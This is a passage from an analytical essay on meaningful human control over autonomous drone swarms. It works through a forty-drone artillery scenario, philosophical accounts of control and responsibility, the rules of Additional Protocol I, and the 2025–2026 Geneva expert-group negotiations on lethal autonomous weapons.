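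But shells scatter around a point that a human picked, whatever is on the ground, while the drones choose their own targets. A tractor three kilometres from the shells' aim point is safe, and a tractor beside the enemy guns is in no more danger than an equal patch of empty field there. The forty drones search the whole box for objects that look like guns, so a tractor three kilometres from the nearest gun may be in more danger than an empty field right next to one. The gunners mainly need to know what is near the aim point, but the swarm's operator needs to know what is in all 25 square kilometres and which of those things the software might mistake for a gun.

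Defenders can also compare the drones to soldiers. A commander who sends a squad into a building does not know which soldier will go through which door or fire at whom. She sets the purpose and the limits, and the soldiers work out the means. The comparison fails because soldiers can judge for themselves. A soldier who sees a child beside his target can hold fire even if nobody mentioned children in the orders, and a court can punish him if he shoots anyway.

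Roff and Moyes similarly object that a weapon cannot be subordinate to its commander as a soldier is, because a machine is neither a moral nor a legal agent. They also mention Roff's comparison of such weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly may have to answer for it. If drones resemble these animals more than soldiers, leaving more to the drones increases the duties of the people who prepare and release them, and no responsibility passes to the drones.

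Mines support the critics' case, but not in the way their argument suggests. A landmine stays where soldiers buried it and explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Its behaviour is very predictable, but the soldiers don't know whom it will kill or when. Boulanin and colleagues see the same problem in autonomous weapons generally, because the surroundings trigger the attack and the user doesn't know or choose its exact target, time or place. Predicting how each unit works is therefore not enough for control, and the example of shells shows that predicting each unit's path isn't necessary either.

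The comparison with mines makes the swarm seem worse than it is in some ways. A mine can stay dangerous for decades and can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer, while the swarm's mission ends after thirty minutes and its software rules out most objects. But a mine stays in place, so people can mark a minefield and walk around it, whereas the drones move around searching for targets.

### Unpredictable routes and unpredictable targets

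The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed a test that helps separate the kinds of unpredictability. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and would not occur if she didn't. The outcome may be a probability, such as a 95% chance of destroying all the guns.

In the forty-drone mission, "drone 17 destroys the third gun" fails the test, because a gust of wind could result in drone 22 destroying it instead. If the operator has marked six guns, "the swarm destroys these six guns and hits nothing else" may pass, however the drones fly and divide the work. In that case, being unable to predict each drone's route or target reduces her control only slightly, unless a route itself endangers people.

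The test is much harder to pass if the drones are allowed to attack any gun in the box, because the operator must then be confident that conditions there resemble those in which engineers tried out the swarm. She may have good grounds for that confidence in an empty desert, but much weaker ones among villages.

The philosopher Miller (2025) distinguishes selecting targets from deciding that a particular person is one of them, which shows why "the human chose the target" can be misleading. People can select targets before a mission by description, for instance all enemy combatants in a certain area, but someone or something must then decide during the mission that a particular person fits the description. In the forty-drone mission the software makes that decision, and the critics' argument is strongest there. Even if the operator has marked six guns, a drone still has to recognise each one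 when it arrives, but it has an expected location to check against.

### How much the operator has to know

Roff and Moyes list four elements of human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and the setting. A human should act in time, and timely intervention should remain possible later. People should also be accountable. None of these requires forecasting each drone's path, because Roff and Moyes ask for predictable functioning "within certain understood parameters". They also accept that another system may have to intervene where a human would be too slow. A drone that loses permission to fire when its radio link fails might meet the condition of timely intervention.

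Their account is stricter about the number of attacks. Like Article 36, they want human control over each attack, and they rule out a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a human order. The commander of each attack has to judge it, so a general's approval of the campaign is not enough. They concede that the law does not settle how far apart the targets may be, or how long a single attack may last. An order to destroy the six guns looks like one attack if they stand in one field. If they are scattered over 25 square kilometres with villages in between, it looks more like several, and the operator would have to judge each one.

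An army could avoid this result by calling the whole half-hour mission a single attack. Roff and Moyes warn against this because the wider the "attack", the less the commander knows about the places where she is using force. This is a good reason to base the size of an attack on what she knows about the area, regardless of the number of drones.

Horowitz and Scharre's standard is less restrictive for swarms. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also have been designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that control is effective. In their view, a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not meaningfully control it.

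Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard from the campaign group International Committee for Robot Arms Control. It requires full awareness of the target area and a means of stopping the attack quickly. They object that people have attacked without full awareness since at least the catapult, so the standard would outlaw weapons that hardly anyone disputes.

By their test, the operator might have meaningful control over the forty drones in a desert that scouts had just searched, provided that the recognition software had passed realistic tests. She probably would not if she had drawn the box on an old map of farmland. But the history of weapons is an uncertain guide here, because a catapult that missed did its damage in one place, while a failing autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, as Horowitz and Scharre themselves observe. This is a reason to require a swarm's operator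 to know more than someone firing a single projectile.

A commentator in the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* doubts that requirements of this kind add anything, since the law of war already obliges commanders to gather information before an attack. But Roff and Moyes reasonably argue that if armies can stretch a legal term such as "attack" to cover half an hour in which weapons hunt for targets on their own, a commander can satisfy the wording of the law while knowing very little. A separate requirement of control would limit how far armies could stretch such terms.

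Boulanin and colleagues derive three kinds of practical measures from the required knowledge. An army can limit the weapon's targets, area, time and effects. It can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out during the operation. It can also have a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues call for combining the three because they can reduce unpredictability or compensate for it.

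The artillery mission limits the weapon but not the environment. If soldiers checked the farms and kept the roads into the box closed for all thirty minutes of the mission, the operator could be much more certain about the effects without being able to predict any individual drone better. This approach fits the defenders' focus on group effects, but "reasonable certainty" has no numerical threshold, so two careful officers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to launch.

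### Whether the swarm responds to human reasons

A person can be present, well informed and able to press a button, and still have little influence on what a weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore look at how people have designed the whole system. They adapt the theory of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. The adapted account has two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

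A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a school bus stops beside one of the guns. The operator would have a strong reason to wait. If the drones detect the bus and hold their fire, the swarm's behaviour tracks that reason. The swarm's behaviour does not track it if the drones cannot detect a bus or have no rule about buses, even if engineers can predict the attack to the second.

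Unpredictable behavior can be a sign that a swarm is tracking its operator's reasons well. If drone 17 turns south because a crowd has gathered on its route, it does what the operator would have wanted, even though she could not have foreseen the turn. Keeping every drone on a fixed path would make the swarm easier to predict but worse at tracking her reasons.

The tracing condition requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want that person to be able to appreciate what the system can do, so formally assigning someone responsibility is not enough. Suppose the software often mistakes tractors for guns at dusk. The engineer knows this but doesn't know when or where the army will fly the swarm, while the operator knows the time and place but has never heard of the fault. Neither is a good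 person to trace the outcome to, because each lacks information the other has. The army could solve this by telling the operator about the fault and training her to recognise when it matters.

Emergent behaviour makes tracing harder. If even the engineers who tuned the swarm don't understand how the drones influence one another, more operator training can't supply that knowledge.

Miller argues that tracking faces a deeper difficulty, because a machine can't recognise a moral reason as a moral reason. At best, programmers can give it physical signs that stand for one, such as a weapon, a uniform of a certain colour and a minimum distance from other people. A swarm can follow these signs in the situations its programmers imagined. But if a farmer's wife brings a rake to the field, or an enemy soldier surrenders in a way nobody programmed, the signs no longer match the reasons they stand for.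 On this view, a swarm can meet the tracking condition only in situations that people have thought through, and an operator should keep it within them.

### More control for less predictable weapons

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think the required control should vary with the task, the setting and the way the weapon works, whereas the accounts so far apply one standard to all weapons. In every case, they want a human to be able to catch the machine's mistakes, to be answerable under criminal law, and to make the moral decision about attacking people or their property. They adapt a five-level scale, which the table applies to the artillery mission.

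| Level | Who selects the target and attacks | Artillery mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The operator marks six guns and the drones divide them |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them | The drones send images of twelve suspected guns and she picks six |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Each drone waits for her permission before it attacks |
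| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a human can stop it | Each drone attacks unless she objects within ten seconds |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks under goals that humans set beforehand | The drones attack any gun they find in the box |

Their default is level 1 or 2, and any less human control requires an international agreement for a particular kind of weapon and use. They accept level 4 only for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects, such as systems that shoot down incoming shells. Swarming, learning and long searches are all reasons for more control, because they can make a weapon harder to predict. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the area and time are limited enough that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. A five-kilometre box is probably too large to meet that condition.

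But they do not condemn every weapon that allocates targets among its members. They consider a salvo of missiles that coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank twice. If the human has ordered the missiles to destroy a specific line of tanks, she has selected the targets, so the attack belongs at level 1. An attack by the operator who marks six guns belongs there for the same reason.

They treat the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a "kill box" for its own target, because they see a missing link between the human decision and the strike, though they call it a borderline case. An early version worked only this way, which did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a human select the target by laser.

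It is less clear that swarming itself should count against a weapon. A swarm under a central planner may be easier to predict than a single drone that learns during its mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini's cautious default makes sense when a manufacturer has little evidence about a design. With good evidence, the design's unpredictability would be a better guide than whether the weapon is a swarm.

### Control spread across an organisation

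In most armed forces, the person who launches a weapon is one of many people who decide on its use. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof criticized discussions of human control for being too narrow. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, examines military practice and concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

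Horowitz and Scharre give an example of how militaries divide decisions among many people. When a pilot bombs a preplanned fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen and approved it long before take-off. The pilot relies on their work and on sensors, and each person is responsible for their own part.

An army could organise the artillery mission in the same way. Intelligence officers would study the box for two days, a lawyer would review the rules for attack, and engineers would set the confidence level the software must reach before a drone fires. A commander would approve the plan, and the operator would launch it. Together, these people might control the effects better than one operator who looked at forty images in a minute.

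A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law offers some support for this broad view. It describes human control as the set of structures people create to manage war, and notes that Moyes's original idea did not involve physical control over the weapon.

However, an organisation can't share knowledge that none of its members has. If intelligence officers have found six guns, someone has examined the objects that the swarm will attack, but if they only suspect that guns are there, nobody has, however many officers have signed the plan. The same difficulty arises with the Dutch government's position, which places human control at the planning stage. Planning works well for known targets but poorly for targets that turn up later, which a loitering swarm is likely to meet.

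### When many people share the responsibility

Suppose drone 17 destroys the tractor and kills the farmer. The operator says she ordered an attack on guns. The engineer says the software performed as specified, and the testers say nobody asked them to try it at dusk. The commander relied on all of them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible.

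Swarms can widen the gap because the harm may come from an interaction between drones. Perhaps drone 22 circled over the tractor to avoid a hill, and drone 17 treated the circling as a sign of a target. Each drone followed its rules, so investigators may find no broken part and no person who made an obvious mistake.

Such gaps are a practical worry as well as a philosophical one. In 2003, an American Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed their pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as an example of a malfunctioning weapon selecting a target that its human controllers had not chosen.

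Miller replies that unpredictability does not remove moral responsibility. Commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon could behave unpredictably are responsible if they use it anyway and it unjustly harms people. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Under what he calls joint responsibility, each person is responsible for their own act and, together with the others, for the result, so the blame doesn't shrink to nothing when more people contribute.

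He also wants armies to create the necessary duties in advance. A military could make one named officer responsible for accepting the software's error rate and another for checking that the box resembles the test conditions. After the strike on the tractor, investigators would know whom to question about each decision. He suggests a court might also hold the whole unit criminally liable for failures to which many people contributed.

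This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is morally responsible, but criminal law may still leave a gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and Roff and Moyes note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. An operator who carelessly trusted the swarm did not intend to kill the farmer. The state could compensate the farmer's family, but compensation would not show that a particular person had done wrong.

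Miller's position also supports the forty-drone mission less than his reply suggests. He argues that control comes in degrees, and that a self-learning weapon may remain under meaningful control if it can't learn during a mission, carries a small charge, flies a short distance and operates far from civilians. But he rejects any weapon that a human can't override after launch. The Ukrainian three-drone attack on a trench could come close to meeting his conditions if the operator can call the drones back, but a mission in which forty drones hunt among villages with a broken radio link does not.

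One of Miller's examples does support control at the level of the group. If a very large number of enemy aircraft attack at once and a human could not fight them off unaided, Miller would allow a defensive weapon to select and attack them. The operator must be able to stop the whole process but need not judge each aircraft. Miller assumes that no civilians are in the area, and even then he calls the case a dilemma, because the weapon might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. An attack by a swarm searching for hidden guns is less urgent, and its targets are less clear.

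He also counts the stakes, such as a nation's survival, among the factors that decide whether control is acceptable. That confuses how much control an operator has with whether using the weapon is excusable. A desperate war may excuse an army for using a weapon it controls poorly, but it does not give the operator more control.

### Dignity and the people behind the average

Some objections would remain even if the swarm never made a mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that anyone who decides to kill someone, even in war, must acknowledge that the target is a person. He thinks an attack by an autonomous weapon is disrespectful because nobody really decides whether the target should live or die. Testing can't resolve this objection, because it applies to the enemy soldiers at the guns as much as to the farmer.

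Susanne Burri, another philosopher, compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Like the lion, the weapon shows no disrespect, but the people who released it still might. Soldiers could reasonably complain about an enemy general who let lions loose in their camp.

Artillery shells are a harder problem for the dignity objection. A gunner who fires at a position ten kilometres away doesn't consider the soldiers there as individuals, yet few people think that every artillery barrage violates human dignity for this reason. But someone has judged that this position, with these soldiers, is a proper target. The operator who marks six guns has made the same judgement about their crews, but if she has marked only a box, no human has judged any particular crew. The dignity objection therefore counts against leaving target selection to the drones, but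 it has little to do with how many there are or how unpredictably they fly.

The farmer can also object to judging the swarm by its average results. Suppose tests show that the swarm causes fewer civilian deaths than an artillery barrage. A commander may say that she chose the safer weapon, and for most people in the area that is true. But the farmer may have been in more danger from the swarm than from the shells, because his old tractor looks like a gun from the air.

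Shells mostly endanger people near the aim point, but recognition errors can endanger anyone in the box who owns a kind of machine that the drones mistake for a target. Software can also make mistakes that no human would make. When researchers have looked for inputs that fool image-recognition programs, the programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for one group of people. Swarm-level tests should therefore report which kinds of object the drones struck by mistake, as well as the total number of errors.

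That would not satisfy someone who thinks each civilian has a right to a human decision. But armies have never met that standard with artillery. A commander who reduces the danger to everyone in the area, including the owners of old tractors, treats each of them better than a commander who insists on human judgement and kills more of them. If an army could show that such a swarm exists, civilian protection would be a strong argument for it.

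### Decisions made in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before launch, setting out what the weapon may and may not do during a period when nobody can intervene. The commander would remain responsible for what follows. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients can state in advance which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

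Someone first has to break a swarm's decision-making down into parts a human can understand. Devitt suggests simulating the swarm at high speed, with many different risks, and showing people the varied results. Commanders would practise with the system at a pace they can follow and learn when it stops and how certain its reports are. They would also have to plan for inaction, for example by deciding whether a robot vessel should reveal its position to help stranded civilians.

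A directive for the forty drones might forbid any attack within 500 metres of a house and order every drone home if fewer than 25 remained. The rules would apply to all the drones, so the commander could write them without predicting any individual flight. A signature on the directive would also show that a particular person had considered losing more than fifteen drones before it happened.

Devitt acknowledges that the comparison is weak. There is considerable evidence that medical directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patients and doctors imagined. She expects war to be at least as hard to plan for, and accepts that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour. She sees some hope because engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and the machine will not reconsider what the commander authorised.

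A commander must also have full information when she signs. If the manufacturer showed her only the successful simulations, or her superiors pressed her to sign the evening before an attack, Devitt's account implies that her decision was not free and informed, so she should not bear all the blame. Even a well-informed commander can only decide about situations that someone has thought to show her. Her directive can cover tractors at dusk if the testers found that the drones mistake them for guns, but if the testers missed this, the drones will attack the farmer's tractor under her orders.

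## What do the law of war and the Geneva talks require of a swarm?

The rules in the law of war concern what a commander attacks, how much civilian harm she expects, and what she does to reduce it. None of them mentions swarms or requires her to predict what each drone will do. Using a swarm could comply with these rules in an empty desert but break them among farms. In September 2026, states at the Geneva talks agreed on non-binding elements for a new instrument on autonomous weapons.

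Most of the existing rules that matter here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### One attack or forty

Article 51 of the Protocol bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the Protocol requires.

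The operator of the forty drones has not named a specific gun when she launches them. Defenders of the swarm can answer that each drone directs its strike at a particular gun once it finds one. That is reasonable if the drones recognise guns well where she uses them, but it fails if they regularly mistake tractors for guns there, because the attack is then directed at whatever looks like a gun. The Protocol does not set an error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate.

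Article 51 also forbids an attacker to bombard several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town, village or similar area as if they were one. This rule addresses the area bombing of the Second World War, when air forces destroyed whole districts to hit the factories in them. If the six guns stood in and around a village, a barrage across the whole village would break the rule, but forty drones could comply by striking each gun separately, even if a single order launched them all. The swarm would lose this advantage over artillery if its software merged nearby detections into one target and sent the drones to bomb the space between them.

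The rule is about objectives, and one attack can have several. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves unclear where one attack ends and the next begins, so forty strikes in half an hour could be one attack or forty.

Whether the mission counts as one attack or six matters most for proportionality. Suppose five of the guns stand in open fields and the sixth stands beside a farmhouse where eight people live. If the mission is one attack, the commander weighs eight expected deaths against the value of destroying the whole battery. If each gun is a separate attack, she weighs the same eight deaths against the value of one gun. The United Kingdom and several other NATO members declared, when they joined the Protocol, that they judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole and not of its isolated parts. A good argument for this is that silencing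 an entire battery may let a column cross a bridge, while destroying one gun may achieve nothing. But it also lets a commander obscure the fact that the strike beside the farmhouse might be disproportionate on its own.

Even if she treats the mission as one attack, Article 57 requires her to consider the gun beside the farmhouse. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives, in the plural, are not civilian, and must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. If destroying the other five would be enough, she should leave that gun out.

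### When the drones choose the order

The December 2025 rolling text by the Geneva expert group (the GGE on LAWS) placed the obligations of the law of war on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A drone cannot take over the commander's judgement of proportionality, but the drones' choices can change the facts that judgement depends on.

Suppose the mission is to protect the bridge for an hour, and destroying four of the guns would silence the battery. If the drones leave the gun by the farmhouse until last, the commander may see that the strike is no longer necessary and cancel it. If they attack it first, the family may die in a strike that could have been avoided. When drones divide up targets through an auction based on distance, a gust of wind could change the order of attack.

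To deal with this, she can check before launch that the attack would be proportionate in any order the drones might choose, which is difficult if there are many targets. Or she can prevent the drones from choosing this part of the order, for example by requiring her approval before any drone attacks the sixth gun.

Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It does not specify to whom this must become apparent. Drone 17's camera might pick up a family in the yard while nobody is watching the video. A narrow reading, under which no duty arises because nothing has become apparent to a person, would reward an army for not looking. It also fits poorly with the duty to take feasible precautions, which earlier CCW protocols define as those that are practically possible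 in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. If the army could have sent the picture to an operator, or programmed the drone to hold fire when it detected people, it would need a good reason for having done neither. Jamming might excuse the failure to send the picture, but a rule stored on the drone would still work.

How a swarm allocates drones to targets has legal consequences too, even when a human has approved every target. Article 57 requires an attacker who can choose between objectives of similar military advantage to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Suppose enemy fire leaves only four armed drones for the six approved guns. An auction based on distance and fuel would send them to the nearest guns, which might include the one beside the farmhouse.

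Designers could add a penalty to each bid to attack a gun near a house. Someone would then have to decide how many extra metres of flight the penalty should equal. An engineer might set that number months before the attack without having seen the area, so a commander who relies on it needs to know what it is and be able to change it. Bids would also need to account for the size of the bomb, because otherwise the auction may send the largest charge to the gun closest to the house.

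### Reviewing the group

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A lawyer who reviewed a swarm's drones only individually would miss much of the risk. A drone that recognises guns well when alone might attack a tractor because its neighbours had gathered over it.

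The review also has to cover changes. If engineers make each drone respond to ten neighbours instead of six, the drones will fly different routes and see objects from different angles, even though the camera, recognition software and bomb are the same. An army might also buy forty drones after a review that covered groups of eight. A narrow reading of "modification" would not cover this because the code is unchanged, although the larger group might have quite different effects.

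States discussed which changes to a weapon should lead to another legal review. The December draft covered changes with a "significant" impact on the functions that identify, select and engage targets, or on the weapon's expected effects. In September 2026 the United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to legal reviewers, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Another United Nations transcript records that the chair adopted "material" in his revised draft because he found words such as "substantially" too ambiguous. Either word would cover the change from six to ten neighbours if it affected what the drones hit, but somebody would have to test the group to find out whether it did.

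Drones that learn during missions are harder still to review, because they may behave differently a month after a lawyer approves them. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses cyber weapons as a guide, since they also change over time and lawyers have had to decide when to review them again.

Delegations also disagreed about testing. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted "realistic" simulations, while the United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might show how a weapon would perform. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security worried that deleting the word "variable" would let armies test in too few environments. For swarms, both Ukraine's and the United Kingdom's positions have merit. Engineers need simulations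 because they cannot fly forty drones through every combination of broken links, but Abeywickrama and colleagues found that physical robots broke a safety rule for longer than simulated ones.

### States outside the Protocol

Several states with large armed forces, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, have not joined Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Their absence matters for swarms because the United States is developing software to command them and Israel has reportedly used one.

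These states are still bound by customary international law, the rules that develop from what states do and accept as law. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are widely accepted as custom. It is less certain that the duty to review new weapons is. According to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It added that accepting the group's text did not mean accepting every rule in it as customary law.

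Ukraine regarded weapons review as an emerging standard. It pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. Membership therefore doesn't reliably show how carefully a state has examined its swarms.

### Which swarms the Geneva text covers

The expert group worked for three years on a set of elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The December draft uses the phrase "functionally integrated combination", under which forty drones that share data and divide up an attack could count as one system. In the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the United States suggested different wording for "functionally integrated". According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand said it could be flexible as long as the text covered weapons and components that work together to identify, select and engage targets.

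The December draft also called for limits on the number of engagements a system can undertake by itself, so the number of strikes allowed depends on whether the forty drones count as one system or forty. A swarm that counts as one system with a limit of six may make six strikes, but forty separate systems with a limit of one each may make forty. Armies would avoid this problem by setting the limit for the whole swarm.

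The group argued longer over swarms and other weapons that attack targets people have chosen. The paragraph describing autonomous weapons contained an exception for a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair read this to mean that people must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. So the exception may cover an operator who marks six guns, but not one who orders the drones to attack any gun in the box.

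Several states had wanted to change the word order to "group of specific targets", as the ICRC had proposed. Bangladesh argued that a "specific group" could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas a "group of specific targets" meant that a human had determined each one. South Korea thought the chair's wording would work if states agreed on its meaning.

The difference could affect a real attack. Suppose the operator orders the swarm to destroy "the battery in the eastern wood", which scouts have identified as a formation without counting its guns. She has determined the group, but the drones must still decide which objects in the wood belong to it, and they could target a farm trailer parked under the trees. Under Bangladesh's preferred wording, she would have to determine the individual guns.

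Ireland shared Brazil and Pakistan's concern about another loophole. The longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's earlier assessment of the targets becomes. If the guns leave after ten minutes and tractors arrive, her six marks on the map no longer represent six guns. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. This would suit swarms, because their members may search or wait for half an hour before they strike.

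The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. A swarm that can search for its own targets might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when the operator has marked six guns for it to attack. The exception would then apply mainly to weapons that can attack only targets people have determined. The two parts of the chair's explanation are hard to reconcile for a swarm that can work in both modes. Türkiye noted that the description is without prejudice to future understandings.

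### Effects that a commander can anticipate and limit

The December draft barred the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The July 2026 draft kept this ban. The ICRC called the ban essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and connected it to the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

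The test is close to the standard that defenders of swarms propose because it concerns effects, though those effects include individual strikes, such as one drone hitting a tractor.

It is less clear whether a forecast in percentages is enough. Suppose the operator knows from tests that the swarm has a 33% chance of hitting at least one wrong object per mission, as in the earlier example with independent errors. She can anticipate how often mistakes happen but not which farmer they will harm. The figure helps her judge proportionality by letting her estimate the expected harm, but it is much less useful for verifying a particular target.

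The word "limited" adds a second condition. A commander might know that a rare shared fault could make all forty drones hit the wrong objects. She could then anticipate the average harm, but might have no way to stop the forty strikes once they began. A cap of six strikes for the whole swarm would limit the harm even if she never learned the cause.

The December draft listed such measures. States should restrict target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate a weapon in time or have it disable itself. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Forty drones that divided the operator's box into new search plots would stay within her parameters, but a drone that followed a gun across the boundary would not. Later drafts replaced this one,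 so the list is evidence of what states were discussing, not of what they finally agreed.

Türkiye understood the agreed measures to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. It did not think they required constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. If other states read the measures the same way, a human could launch the forty-drone mission and let the drones carry out the rest, provided that the limits she set were strict enough for the area where they operated.

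### "Predictable", "explainable" and "traceable"

The July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable in their operation and functioning. None of those four words appeared in the December draft. The ICRC wanted states to keep the requirement, which went further than the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. A swarm with foreseeable group effects might still fail to meet the requirement if nobody could predict or explain how individual drones picked their targets.

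The day before the chair revised the draft, several delegations asked for a weaker requirement. Australia accepted that the terms mattered to many states but saw a problem with using words that have separate technical meanings. It wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", so that a weapon would only have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently". France, Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier, and Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text would set.

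The qualifier would have helped swarms, because an operator can judge an attack without foreseeing an individual drone's harmless route. But armies could disagree about how much is sufficient, and each would probably judge its own weapons.

The United Kingdom also had a concern about "traceable". The British delegate explained that in technical usage the word generally means that people can reconstruct an AI system's data and the logic behind its outputs. Some readers might instead take it to mean that investigators can trace a weapon's actions to a responsible person. Because the technical meaning is close to explainability, the delegate thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability. She didn't object to keeping traceability where the text tied it to explainability.

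Her account of the technical meaning is fair, but the two ideas should be kept separate. Investigators might have a complete log of the messages and sensor readings that led drone 17 to attack and still be unable to explain why its neural network classified the tractor as a gun. Or the manufacturer might have a good general explanation of such errors but no log from that day. An army can require logs even if it cannot fully explain the network.

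Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep the terms "predictability" and "reliability". Ukraine, which uses small swarms in combat, supported both as "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user of a weapon would want them. The speaker for Utrecht University answered states that doubted whether the terms were relevant to the law of war. The Protocol does not name predictability as a separate duty, but a commander cannot take precautions or judge proportionality unless she can foresee the effects of an attack.

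The same speaker suggested spreading the substance of the terms across the text instead of listing them as labels in one paragraph. The text already covered predictability in the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and reliability in the provisions on testing. It covered traceability least, so the speaker proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

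The chair's revised draft of 3 September still contained the disputed terms, with added explanations. He acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed terms of the law of war. The group adopted its final report by consensus the following night, with the disputed terms removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It adds that the report dropped references to design, development and ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from international law in general to the law of war.

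Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. It campaigns for a treaty, so words such as "watered down" are unsurprising, but its list of deletions is specific and anyone with the report can check it. The list does not show which state insisted on removing each term.

According to the same account, the final report still describes autonomous weapons, requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law of war, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The ban on effects that a commander cannot anticipate and limit was paragraph 32 of the July draft. It is probably still in the report in some form, because on the last day Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that states had agreed on.

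If so, the deletions matter less for predictability than for the other qualities. A commander would still need to anticipate what the swarm will do to people and objects on the ground. But the deletions removed an explicit requirement that users be able to explain a drone's choice or reconstruct it afterwards, both of which are particularly difficult with a swarm.

### What the states and the ICRC want

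The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but wanted two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that use target profiles representing people or that can be triggered by people's presence. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after they get off and it is no longer one. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object.

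The forty-drone mission could satisfy the first rule if the drones identified targets by detecting the guns and not their crews. It could satisfy the second if they attacked only guns, because artillery guns are military by nature. A swarm that searched trenches for soldiers on its own would break the first rule, however accurate it was. The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

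The states that want a treaty differ in what they would accept before one is agreed. Austria and Brazil regretted that the chair had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons, but both were willing to work with his revised draft. Switzerland called that draft the minimum basis for going further and wanted to preserve its two tiers, which ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

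The Geneva forum decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. Its advantage is that its members include all the major military powers, as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* points out. A treaty made elsewhere might be stricter but leave out the countries with the most advanced swarms.

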